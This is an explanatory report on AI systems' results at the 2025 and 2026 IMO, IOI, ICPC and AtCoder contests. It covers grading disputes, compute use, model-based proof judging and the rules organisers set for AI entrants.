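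Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, criticised the companies for setting and marking their own exam. They did not write the problems, so the complaint about setting the exam is probably about the conditions. The complaint about marking applies much more to OpenAI than to Google, and it matters less because both companies posted their proofs online, where anyone could look for mistakes. One reader who replied to the coordinator's post checked both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected them all to get sevens, despite some odd and long-winded writing. The complaint about the conditions is harder to answer, because a published proof reveals very little about how the company got it.

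The coordinator also noted that the IMO publishes a student's marks even when they are zero, whereas a company that did badly in 2025 could keep its result private. The published results were therefore likely to be better, on average, than those of all the systems that tried.

### The dispute over when to announce

OpenAI published its result on Saturday, July 19, the day of the closing ceremony. The next day, Harmonic said that the IMO's board had asked it and the other participating AI companies to wait until July 28, so that the students would get the attention first. Google published its result on Monday, July 21.

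Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had held back its result out of respect for that request and had since received permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied, in a post that Willison quotes, that OpenAI had spoken to a board member before announcing. Brown said the board member had asked only that OpenAI wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so.

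Both accounts could be true, because the request for a longer wait went to companies working with the IMO, and OpenAI was not one of them. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI never entered and ran its own test of the model on the problems. Brown said that the IMO had invited the company months earlier to a version with Lean proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and nobody offered it a version that accepted them.

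*OpenAI jumps gun* describes OpenAI's announcement as an apparent breach of an embargo agreement, but it could only be a breach if OpenAI had agreed to the embargo. The announcement could have been inconsiderate even if it broke no agreement. *IMO 2025* complains that coverage of the AI results displaced coverage of the students.

The episode also gave companies a reason to avoid official grading. Google had to wait for permission to announce its result, and by then OpenAI, which had chosen its own graders, had already announced the same score.

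### How the public models did

Neither gold-medal model was on sale in July 2025. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and Google planned to give a version of its model to selected testers before releasing it to subscribers.

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on new mathematics contests, ran publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. None scored above 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today, and the bronze cutoff was 19. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, finished 22 points behind Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models.

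MathArena had each model attempt every problem four times and averaged the scores. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and then judged them in a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons. The public models therefore had a good deal of computing power, although nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows how it compared with what those companies used.

The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gap was much less impressive than it looked. Epoch relied on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for those he calls "brutal."

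| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. The 2025 IMO had one extremely hard problem and no others with a difficulty rating above 25, which had happened only once before since 2000. Any system that could solve problems only up to a rating somewhere between 25 and 50 would have scored 35 points, so the companies' identical scores are poor evidence that their systems were equally good.

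Epoch AI also found that earlier models could already do most of what the five solved problems required. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the hardest of the five, in one of its four attempts and came fairly close on problems 4 and 5. Google had reported in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. On this view, the new models' main advance was reliability, because they submitted one proof for each problem and made no logical errors in five of them.

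Reliability can matter a great deal, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model can prove five of the problems, but only one attempt in three is free of serious gaps, and a flawed proof earns nothing. With one attempt at each problem, it will average about 12 points and have a 1 in 243 chance of getting all five right. If it makes four attempts at each and always submits a sound proof when it has one, its average rises to 28. A model can therefore score well below bronze and still have most of the mathematics needed for silver.

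Problem 1 fits this explanation less well, because none of the public models MathArena tested solved it. In the problem, n straight lines must cover a triangle of dots with n dots along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the contestant has to find which numbers of sunny lines are possible.

When n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3n − 3 dots around its edge, and a line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them. So n such lines cover at most 2n dots, which is fewer than 3n − 3 when n is greater than 3. Removing the line along the side and the dots on it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3.

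Chen's reference solution makes the reduction in one sentence. Google's and OpenAI's models took paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. It guessed that the new models had simply had enough time to work around this. That may be right, but getting around a weakness on the easiest problem is still an improvement a user would notice.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang provided more evidence for Epoch AI's view. They built software that had Gemini 2.5 Pro check and revise its own proofs, and reported that it solved the same five problems. In the first version, they told the model to use induction on problem 1 and coordinate geometry on problem 2. The other three problems alone would be worth 21 points, enough for bronze. Huang and Yang worked after the exam, when solutions were public, and Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified their result.

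The 22-point gap is a fair measure of what a customer who didn't write special software would have missed in July 2025, but it probably exaggerates the difference between the underlying models. The reliability that separated them was still valuable, because anyone who wants to use a proof needs to know that it is right, and checking a flawed proof can take longer than writing a new one.

### The official procedure in 2026

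The IMO had a clearer procedure for AI systems when it met in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Xiaohongshu, as reported by AFP, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and the procedure banned all human help while the systems were running. The companies had a set time to submit their solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking.

The new procedure dealt with several of the complaints from 2025. Companies no longer had to find a coordinator at a party, and marking by people OpenAI had chosen would not have counted as official. But a ban on human help is harder to enforce than a deadline, because someone independent would have to watch the system run. Unlike Kaggle, the procedure also didn't put the systems on equal hardware. NVIDIA's report implies that its system used an average of more than 500 high-end processors over the nine hours.

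Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, reported a perfect score of 42 with a model called dots-note-3.0. Huawei reported the same score for its Celia system. Only seven of the 666 students matched them.

According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Xiaohongshu entered the lightest model in its new family, which also includes two larger ones. The company promised to release dots-note-3.0 openly "in the near future". Outsiders could then try the model themselves, but they would also need the software and settings from the competition to repeat the result.

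### NVIDIA's open-weight system

NVIDIA's system scored 30 points, solving four problems fully and earning one point each on problems 3 and 6. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* lists students with 29 points in joint 40th place, so only 39 students scored 30 or more. Problems 3 and 6 were hard for people too. The six members of one national team scored 36 of 42 possible points on problem 1, but 8 on problem 3 and 3 on problem 6.

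*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Some of the people behind the system had been on NemoSkills, the NVIDIA team that won AIMO's second Progress Prize with a 14-billion-parameter model. This time they did not have to work within Kaggle's limits.

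They used three versions of the model, the first of which was the ordinary release. They trained the second on 414,890 worked examples, starting from proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. About 70% of the examples were about judging proofs or judging other judgments, and only 14% were first attempts at a proof. The third version learned by trial and error on 9,597 problems that the ordinary model could solve in one to three of four attempts. A model learns little this way from problems it always or never solves.

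For each olympiad problem, the system worked as follows:

1. The three versions wrote 384 proofs between them. They used eight different prompts, which encouraged different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or looking for counterexamples.
2. The two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments rated it complete and correct.
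3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best and had all three versions rewrite them using the judges' criticisms. This produced 192 new proofs. The system could repeat the judging and rewriting until it had completed eight rounds.
4. For the final choice, each version marked the remaining candidates 16 times on the IMO's seven-point scale. The system submitted the one with the highest average.

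The system used no internet access or formal proof checker, so everything depended on how well the models could judge English proofs.

The whole run took about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or roughly 800 hours a problem. In AIMO's second contest, an entry had 20 hours on much weaker chips for all 50 problems, or 0.4 hours each. The run therefore used about 2,000 times as many hours per problem, before allowing for its faster chips.

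The system had used about 30% of this computing power by the time it found all six proofs it would submit. The rest went to finishing rounds already under way and looking for better answers to problems 3 and 6.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested whether making more attempts helps. The version trained by trial and error scored 135 out of 210 points on 30 practice problems, with 128 attempts at each. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the other specially trained version instead, which took about as much computing power, raised it to 159, because the two versions tended to solve different problems. The AIMO entries had similarly gained only one or two correct answers from a faster machine.

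NVIDIA let the system keep running after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better proof for problem 6, one of the hard problems. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave the new proof four points, which would have brought the total to 33. The system did not improve its result on problem 3 with the extra time.

NVIDIA released the specially trained versions, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. The IMO could confirm only that a proof was right, but anyone with enough hardware can rerun this system and check whether it produces proofs of the same quality. In that respect, outsiders can learn more from NVIDIA's 30-point result than from a closed model's higher score.

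The system also reached the standard for AIMO's grand prize, but that wins the money only in a competition that AIMO has approved.

### Where the model graders went wrong

During the exam, NVIDIA's system estimated its own score at about 32, two points too high. Afterwards, Moshkov and colleagues had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 mark the proofs, and it also gave them about 32. All the extra points were on problems 3 and 6.

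An error of two points out of 42 is small, but the official graders gave these two proofs only two points in total, and the models gave them about four. The jury's models came from three companies, so the mistake was probably not specific to NVIDIA's models, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot.

They had designed the system to judge its own proofs very strictly. To test different acceptance rules, they used 300 proofs from a practice run and counted a proof as correct if the outside jury gave it full marks.

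| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version, all 8 judgments favourable | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 favourable (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 favourable | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 favourable | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system can recover from rejecting 81% of correct proofs. A rejected proof stays in the pool, and the system may improve it in the next round or submit it at the end. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search on that problem.

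Even the strict rule let some errors through. In the practice run, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one lost a single point for a small formality. The other was worthless because a counterexample disproved its conclusion, but all three versions of the model had each judged it perfect eight times. More judgments from the same models would probably not have caught the error.

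The 1.1% figure may be too low because it depends on a jury of models judging proofs correctly, and the same kind of jury had graded proofs too leniently at the IMO. The sample was also deliberately filled with difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the percentages can be used to compare the rules but not to predict how often the system would fail on a new exam.

### Official and unofficial perfect scores

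It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic entered officially in 2026. Within days of the contest, AFP reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first companies to announce results, and it mentioned no official entry from the other three. This omission is weak evidence that they stayed out, because a company could have announced its results later, as NVIDIA did, or chosen not to announce a disappointing score.

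Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did appear unofficially. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models and reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42.

| System | Score | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders |
| A model from OpenAI | 42 | Unknown |
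| A model from Anthropic | 42 | Unknown |
| A model from Axiom Math | 42 | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 42 | Unknown |

Das's results deserve less weight than the official ones. AFP doesn't say who marked the proofs, how many attempts the models had, or whether they could search the web, where solutions appear soon after the exam. Menlo Ventures has also invested in Anthropic. If Das used a model to mark the proofs, NVIDIA's experience suggests that the scores on problems 3 and 6 are the most doubtful.

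They are still plausible. The official results from Huawei and Xiaohongshu show that AI systems could solve all six problems in July 2026, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were among the strongest in the world. Unlike the gold-medal models of 2025, these models were also available to people outside the companies.

Das concluded that frontier AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". The test was reported on LinkedIn and its results weren't official, but six systems reportedly scored 42, the maximum. If they really can solve every problem, the IMO can no longer show which of them is best.

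## Frontier systems in elite programming contests

Programming contests avoid most of the arguments over marking that followed the 2025 IMO, because the organisers' computers mark each submitted program by running it on hidden test cases. Between July and September 2025, OpenAI ran AI systems at three elite contests, and Google DeepMind ran one at the last of them.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest company, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO, is for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. The four runs took place under quite different conditions.

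| | AtCoder heuristic final, OpenAI | IOI, OpenAI | ICPC World Finals, OpenAI | ICPC World Finals, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 2nd, behind one human | 533.29 of 600, 6th | 12 of 12 problems | 10 of 12 problems |
| Best human result | 1st | 591.23 | 11 | 11 |
| Place | Exhibition match at the Tokyo final | Online track | AI track, with staff in Baku | Remote |
| Time | 10 hours | 5 hours on each of two days | 5 hours | 5 hours, starting 10 minutes late |
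| Hardware for the models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Models | One, unnamed | Several, unnamed | GPT-5 and an experimental model | Several agents running an advanced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Submissions | At most one every 5 minutes | At most 50 per problem | 20 in total | 17 for the 10 solved problems |
| Judge | AtCoder's tests | The IOI's tests | The ICPC's tests | The ICPC's tests |
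| On sale at the time | No | Unknown | GPT-5 only | Only a lighter version |

Neither company disclosed what hardware its models ran on or how much computing they used, so the results are good evidence of which problems the systems could solve, but not of the computing resources they needed. The number of submissions is also a poor measure of those resources, because a system can write and test any number of programs before submitting one.

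### The robot puzzle at AtCoder

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals, and AtCoder (2025) announced that the event would include an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI". The match was part of the heuristic final on July 16. In a heuristic contest, contestants compete to find the best answer they can and aren't expected to find a perfect one.

The finalists had ten hours to work on a single problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots stand on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each has its own destination. The contestant's program may first add walls to the grid and divide the robots into groups. It then gives commands, each moving one robot or a whole group by one cell. The aim is to get every robot to its destination with as few commands as possible.

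If ten robots each have to travel 20 cells, moving them separately takes 200 commands. Moving them as a group takes only 20, but they all go in the same direction. A well-placed wall can stop one robot while the others keep moving, so a good plan uses walls to send robots to different places with the same commands.

The program gets two seconds to plan for each layout, and its score depends on how few commands it uses compared with the best program in the contest. If the best program uses 300 commands for a layout and another uses 400, the second earns 75% of the points. During the contest, the standings were based on 50 test layouts. The final ranking used 2,000 layouts and only each contestant's last submission.

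According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model ran entirely by itself for the ten-hour contest. It led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. The model finished second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

A ranking based on one problem is not very precise, because a different problem might have suited the model better or worse. But OpenAI could not have kept a bad result private, because AtCoder had announced the match in advance and streamed it. This makes the result less prone to selective reporting than the IMO results of the same month. AtCoder also has an algorithm final, whose problems have exact answers. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not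 yet good enough to compete in it in 2025.

### Fifty submissions at the IOI

The IOI has six problems, each worth 100 points. The organisers divide a problem into subtasks with different input limits, so a program too slow for large inputs can still earn some of the points.

At IOI 2025, OpenAI's system scored 533.29, above the gold cutoff of 438.3, and only five of the 330 students did better. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* shows that the system got full marks on three problems and lost 7, 25 and 35 points on the others. The human winner was still clearly ahead, losing fewer than nine points in the whole contest.

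A year earlier, an OpenAI system had narrowly missed a bronze medal and placed in the 49th percentile. OpenAI had trained custom models for previous contests but used a group of general-purpose models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The improvement therefore didn't come from more specialised training.

With several models writing programs and a limit of 50 submissions per problem, the system had to select which programs to submit. OpenAI has not published the details of this step. A team at NVIDIA has published its own method, GenCorrect, which gives an idea of how much work can go on behind 50 submissions. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe it as follows:

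1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the software discards any that don't compile.
2. The software sorts the rest into as many as ten groups of similar programs and picks the most promising one from each group. This stops it from wasting submissions on ten versions of the same idea.
3. It submits those ten programs and receives a score for each subtask.
4. It gives the model the scores and three of the earlier programs, and the model writes a new batch.

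After five rounds, the model has used up the 50 submissions and may have written 1,000 programs for one problem. On the IOI 2025 problems, NVIDIA's larger model averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem, well below the gold cutoff, and 502 after five rounds, well above it. An IOI score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the system makes and how well it chooses among them.

### The ICPC World Finals

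At the ICPC, a program has to pass every hidden test to count. The organisers rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by time. For each solved problem, they add the minutes from the start of the contest until the judge accepted the program, plus 20 for each earlier wrong submission.

The 2025 final took place in Baku on September 4, with 139 teams. OpenAI and Google announced their results 13 days later, within five minutes of each other.

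OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The company's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last on the ninth try. The models could run their code to test it but had no internet access.

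OpenAI claimed only that GPT-5's first submission was right for 11 problems, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* describes GPT-5 as getting them right on its first attempt. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky said in an interview that both GPT-5 and the experimental model had tried the problems multiple times (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*). The experimental model had to recognise which of GPT-5's answers were right, so it deserves some of the credit for those 11.

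GPT-5 was already on sale, but it is unclear whether customers could have got the same results. In the Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings (2025) started, one competitive programmer wrote that the public version had not solved a recent contest problem after more than 40 minutes. This is only an anecdote, but customers also lacked the experimental model that chose between GPT-5's answers.

TechRepublic also reports that the AI systems had the same hardware as the students. This can only mean the machines that tested the submitted programs, because GPT-5 would not have run on a student team's workstation. According to a statement quoted in the Codeforces discussion, the OpenAI team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

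Google's system solved ten problems, eight in the first 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran and tested their code, then improved it using all the agents' attempts. Google gives the system's total time as 677 minutes, which is longer than the five-hour contest because it adds up the times for all ten problems. That total would have put it second among the student teams.

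Google notes in its announcement that the ICPC accepted its solutions but did not validate the system that produced them. The IMO's organisers also confirmed only the answers.

### The problem no student team solved

Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, and no student team solved it. The program has to configure a network of ducts so that liquid fills all the connected reservoirs as quickly as possible. A duct can be partly open, so a program cannot try all of the infinitely many settings.

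Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority. Once the priorities are fixed, dynamic programming can find the best duct settings by solving small parts of the problem first and building on those answers. The priorities still have to be found, and Gemini used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that the right ones are those that constrain the flow most.

Plotting the outcome for every choice of priorities gives a bowl shape with a single lowest point. A ternary search finds that point by comparing two positions, discarding the part of the range that cannot contain it, and repeating. Gemini's program nests these searches to handle several priorities at once.

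OpenAI also said that GPT-5 had solved Problem C, according to a comment on Codeforces. If so, the problem that took OpenAI nine submissions was a different one. No student team solved C, so the best team, which solved 11 problems, must have solved all the others, including that one. The Decoder later wrote that no human team had solved OpenAI's hardest problem, which seems to confuse it with C.

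### Why these contests suit frontier developers

In a programming contest, the organisers run only the program that the AI system wrote, so OpenAI and Google could get official results while keeping their models on their own servers and using as much computing as they wanted. In a Kaggle contest, the organisers run the entire AI system, and the rules don't allow developers to keep their models on their own servers or use unlimited computing.

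This also means the companies have to publish very little. Google and OpenAI posted the programs they submitted, which anyone can check, but a program for filling reservoirs reveals almost nothing about how to train a model that can write it. To win an ARC or AIMO prize, the companies would have had to publish far more.

The IOI and ICPC organisers also risk less than ARC by sending their problems to a closed model once the contest has started. Unlike ARC's private puzzles, these problems are new for each contest and become public afterwards.

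Automatic marking makes the results hard to dispute. At the ICPC, OpenAI could submit its programs to the contest's judging system and get a verdict straight away, instead of choosing its own graders as it had for the IMO.

Most people understand what it means to beat all but five of the world's best young programmers, but explaining why 24% on ARC-AGI-2 was a winning score takes much longer. Prize money is clearly not the attraction, since AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists a first prize of 500,000 yen, or about $3,400, and OpenAI was paying to sponsor the event. El-Kishky said the contests were "just sort of a way to benchmark progress" rather than an end in themselves.

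### AtCoder in 2026

OpenAI returned to AtCoder in July 2026, sponsored the event again and competed in both finals. The heuristic final now lasted two days, and the organisers had chosen a problem they hoped would favour people. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), anyone who beat the AI and finished first would receive a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen on top of the first prize.

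Nobody won it. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, told Understanding AI that the system had "completely demolished" the human competitors. Psyho guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm final and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The table combines the point values from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) with the account in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

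| Problem | Points | When OpenAI's system solved it | Solved by any human finalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Within about an hour | Yes |
| B | 900 | Within about an hour | Yes |
| C | 1,500 | Within about an hour | No |
| D | 2,500 | After about three hours | Yes |
| E | 2,500 | Later in the contest | No |

The best human's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D, because no other combination adds up to that total without E. People and the AI system found different problems hard. The system quickly solved C, which no human solved, but needed about three hours for D. Some finalists may have skipped C to spend their time on D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

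Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that problems D and E were significantly harder than any the team had seen on AtCoder. In earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

Psyho noticed that earlier AI systems either found a solution quickly or not at all, but this one solved D after repeated failures.

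OpenAI disclosed more about this system than about its 2025 entry. Minaiev said it had no internet access and consisted of one model and a small harness for using more computing during the contest. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which went on sale that week, so customers could buy something close to the winning model, though not necessarily the harness or the same amount of computing. The 2025 entry had used an internal model that OpenAI did not name.

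### The IOI in 2026

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 contestants. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems.

NVIDIA ran the system before the problems became public and kept to the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions. But the run was not an official entry, and nobody from the IOI supervised it. The system used a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra with extra training for programming contests. NVIDIA also used Nemotron 3 Ultra to score 30 points at the IMO.

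NVIDIA's score is almost the same as OpenAI's 533.29 from the year before, but it was 37 points above that year's best student, while OpenAI's had been 58 points below. The gold cutoff fell from 438.3 to 361.12, which suggests that the 2026 problems were harder.

OpenAI's 2025 result is better supported in one respect, because it came from the IOI's own online track. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the software for running it, which partly makes up for this. Outsiders will then be able to test whether the system can reach similar scores, although they can't repeat the run on unseen problems.

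The Decoder expected the 2026 IOI to be OpenAI's next target. Ficek and colleagues believe theirs was the first AI system to outscore the best human on any IOI problem set. If they are right, OpenAI either did not take part, did worse than the best student, or kept its result private.

### Whether unlimited computing makes the comparison unfair

A time limit restricts a company with a data centre less than it restricts a person. In a five-hour contest, a student gets five hours of thinking, while a company can run a thousand copies of its model at once and get thousands of hours of work done. Critics therefore compare these results to a car beating sprinters in a race.

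Organisers of ordinary contests share some of this concern. A month before the 2025 exhibition match, AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) banned entrants in its regular heuristic contests from automatically generating large numbers of outputs. AtCoder worried that results would otherwise be "driven primarily by computational resources".

Working on problems in parallel can greatly improve an ICPC time score. Suppose a contest has ten problems that each take half an hour. Someone who solves them one after another finishes the first after 30 minutes, the second after 60, and so on, for a total of 1,650 minutes. A system that works on all ten at once finishes each after 30 minutes, for a total of 300, even though it is no faster at any single problem. The three members of a real team can think about different problems, but they share one computer, so they have to take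 turns writing and testing their programs.

Google's time of 677 minutes and the resulting second place are therefore a poor measure of how the system compares with students. The number of problems it solved is a better measure, because a parallel system still has to find a correct solution to each one.

Supporters of these tests reply that the main question was whether AI could solve such problems at all. This is a good answer for the ICPC, the IOI and AtCoder's algorithm final, where a program has to pass hidden tests. A model that cannot find the idea behind Problem C would not solve it in a thousand attempts. A few years earlier, no amount of computing would have been enough. El-Kishky recalled that GPT-4's programs were so bad that they crashed the computer meant to test them.

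But this reply supports only the claim that a system solved all 12 problems, which is true however much computing it used. The companies made the broader claim that a system would have placed first. That claim compares the system with teams that had one computer and five hours, so it is reasonable to ask what resources the system had.

The reply doesn't work for the heuristic finals. Any working program solves the robot puzzle to some extent and is scored on how well it does, so extra attempts can directly improve the score. Psyho guessed that people would have needed several more days in 2026, which treats the result as a difference in speed. If that guess is right, OpenAI's system did at least several extra days of expert work within a two-day contest, at an unknown price.

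Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, built an agent from several companies' frontier models and won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, spending about $1,300 on computing. The field was weaker than at the World Tour Finals. The budget wasn't enormous, but it was far more than most people would spend to enter a programming contest.

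## Rules that human contests set for AI systems

Before an AI system can take part in a contest for people, the organisers have to decide whether to allow AI at all, what rules to set for computing power, and when the system gets the problems. A company could leak the problems to students if it gets them early, and solutions may already be online if it gets them late. The organisers also have to decide who runs the system, who marks its answers, what the company has to disclose about the run, and when it may announce the result.

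In 2025, organisers made many of these decisions at the last minute. The IMO had not specified what official marking of an AI system involved, and the IOI drafted its rules during the event. The fullest written rules so far come from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), which added a separate AI Models Track to its contest in August 2026.

### How the IOI wrote its rules in a week

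The International Committee, which runs the IOI between yearly meetings of its General Assembly, met in Sucre, Bolivia, shortly before and during the 2025 contest (IOI, 2025). The president, Sun Teck Tan, told members that some AI companies had been invited to compete on site. The idea had come up in sponsorship talks after the committee's March meeting, without the committee's involvement. Nobody had signed an agreement, and the organisers had a protocol only for the one company that was coming in person.

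Benjamin Burton, a former president, warned the committee that the IMO had faced "immense backlash" over AI companies. People there had objected to the secrecy and short notice, and wanted the attention to stay on the students. Burton also asked the organisers to tell all volunteers, so that anyone with a personal objection could step aside.

By July 28 the committee had draft rules, and nobody objected to them. They treated companies in the contest hall differently from those taking part online:

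| | On site | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks for human help | IOI staff | Nobody (an honour system) |
| What the company can say about human help | IOI staff verified that there was no meaningful human interaction | It must say that nobody verified or supervised this |
| What it can say about limits | It had the same time and submission limits as the students | The same |

Both kinds of entrant needed the IOI's approval before publishing, although the IOI could not withhold it unreasonably. They also had to wait one week from the start of the closing ceremony, and they could not mention other AI companies in their announcements. The IOI asked them to report any human interaction in as much detail as possible.

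OpenAI's sixth place at IOI 2025 came from the online track. The IOI's judging system therefore supports the score of 533.29, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's statement that nobody helped the models during the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu also said the system had beaten all the other AI entrants. Her claim names no other company, but it comes close to breaking the rule against mentioning them. It is also hard to check, because a company that did worse had little reason to publish its score.

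### Money and the General Assembly

Many delegates were angry about how the organisers had handled the matter. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), which cover the General Assembly, report that Tan apologised, the day before the AI contest was due to begin, for the lack of communication. Tan told delegates that one company was taking part on site and four remotely. The committee had earlier heard of only two remote companies, so either more had joined or the organisers had lost track.

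OpenAI was one of the IOI's new sponsors. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked how much the AI companies were paying but did not get a figure. The treasurer told the committee that the amounts were substantial but were part of private sponsorship agreements.

The IOI has good reason to want sponsorship money. Its starting budget for 2026 listed €27,500 in income, while its central sponsorship came to roughly €300,000, according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*. Nobody has published OpenAI's share. Sponsorship helped the companies get in, but it doesn't seem to have got them easy terms on publicity. They had to accept a week's delay, a veto over their wording and, for online entrants, a compulsory disclosure that nobody had supervised the run.

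In a straw poll, a solid majority of the assembly was "mostly okay" with going ahead the next day, on the understanding that this did not commit it to future AI contests. After a longer discussion later in the week, delegates backed the idea of an AI competition by 32 votes to 1 in another straw poll, but pushed strongly to hold it only on site. The IOI's scientific committee also recommended accepting only on-site results as official, to rule out leaked problems and uncontrolled human help.

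An on-site rule could be awkward for frontier developers, whose largest models run in data centres. The 2025 draft gave lack of internet access as an example of what staff would check, but did not specify whether a company could still connect to its own servers. If it could not, the company would have to bring enough hardware to the hall or enter a smaller model.

The IOI had still not decided whether to hold an AI contest in 2026 when the committee met in Tashkent that February. Tan said the intention was to hold one, but the secretary pointed out that the committee had not agreed to it. The minutes describe interest as "cautious but open". The committee set up a working group, and one member stressed that it would need a clear plan by June.

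The IOI contest rules for 2026 cover only students and do not mention AI systems. NVIDIA ran its system on that year's problems without IOI supervision. This may be because there was no official AI contest, or because NVIDIA chose not to enter one.

### How the IOAI's AI track works

Students at the IOAI build machine-learning solutions to set tasks. According to TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 473 students from 108 countries attended in Astana, Kazakhstan. The AI Models Track gave AI systems the tasks from the students' individual rounds and ranked the systems separately from the students.

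Any organisation could enter up to three models, including one that was not available to the public. IOAI charged nothing for the first and €25,000 for each additional one, except that sponsors got two free. Its rules, together with the questions and answers in IOAI's *AI Model Track*, set out the following procedure:

1. At the start of each of the two student rounds, the organisation receives three tasks through Kaggle. It must keep them secret until IOAI publishes them.
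2. An employee starts the AI system with a short prompt supplied by IOAI. The system then has six hours. Employees may watch its output and restart a service that fails, but they may not correct or improve its answers. If the system stops by itself, they may only send another standard prompt telling it to continue.
3. The system runs on the organisation's own hardware, with no limit on computing power. It writes code for each task and submits it to Kaggle, up to 50 times per task.
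4. Kaggle runs the submitted code on a standard machine with one graphics processor and scores the result. Each run should take less than 30 minutes.
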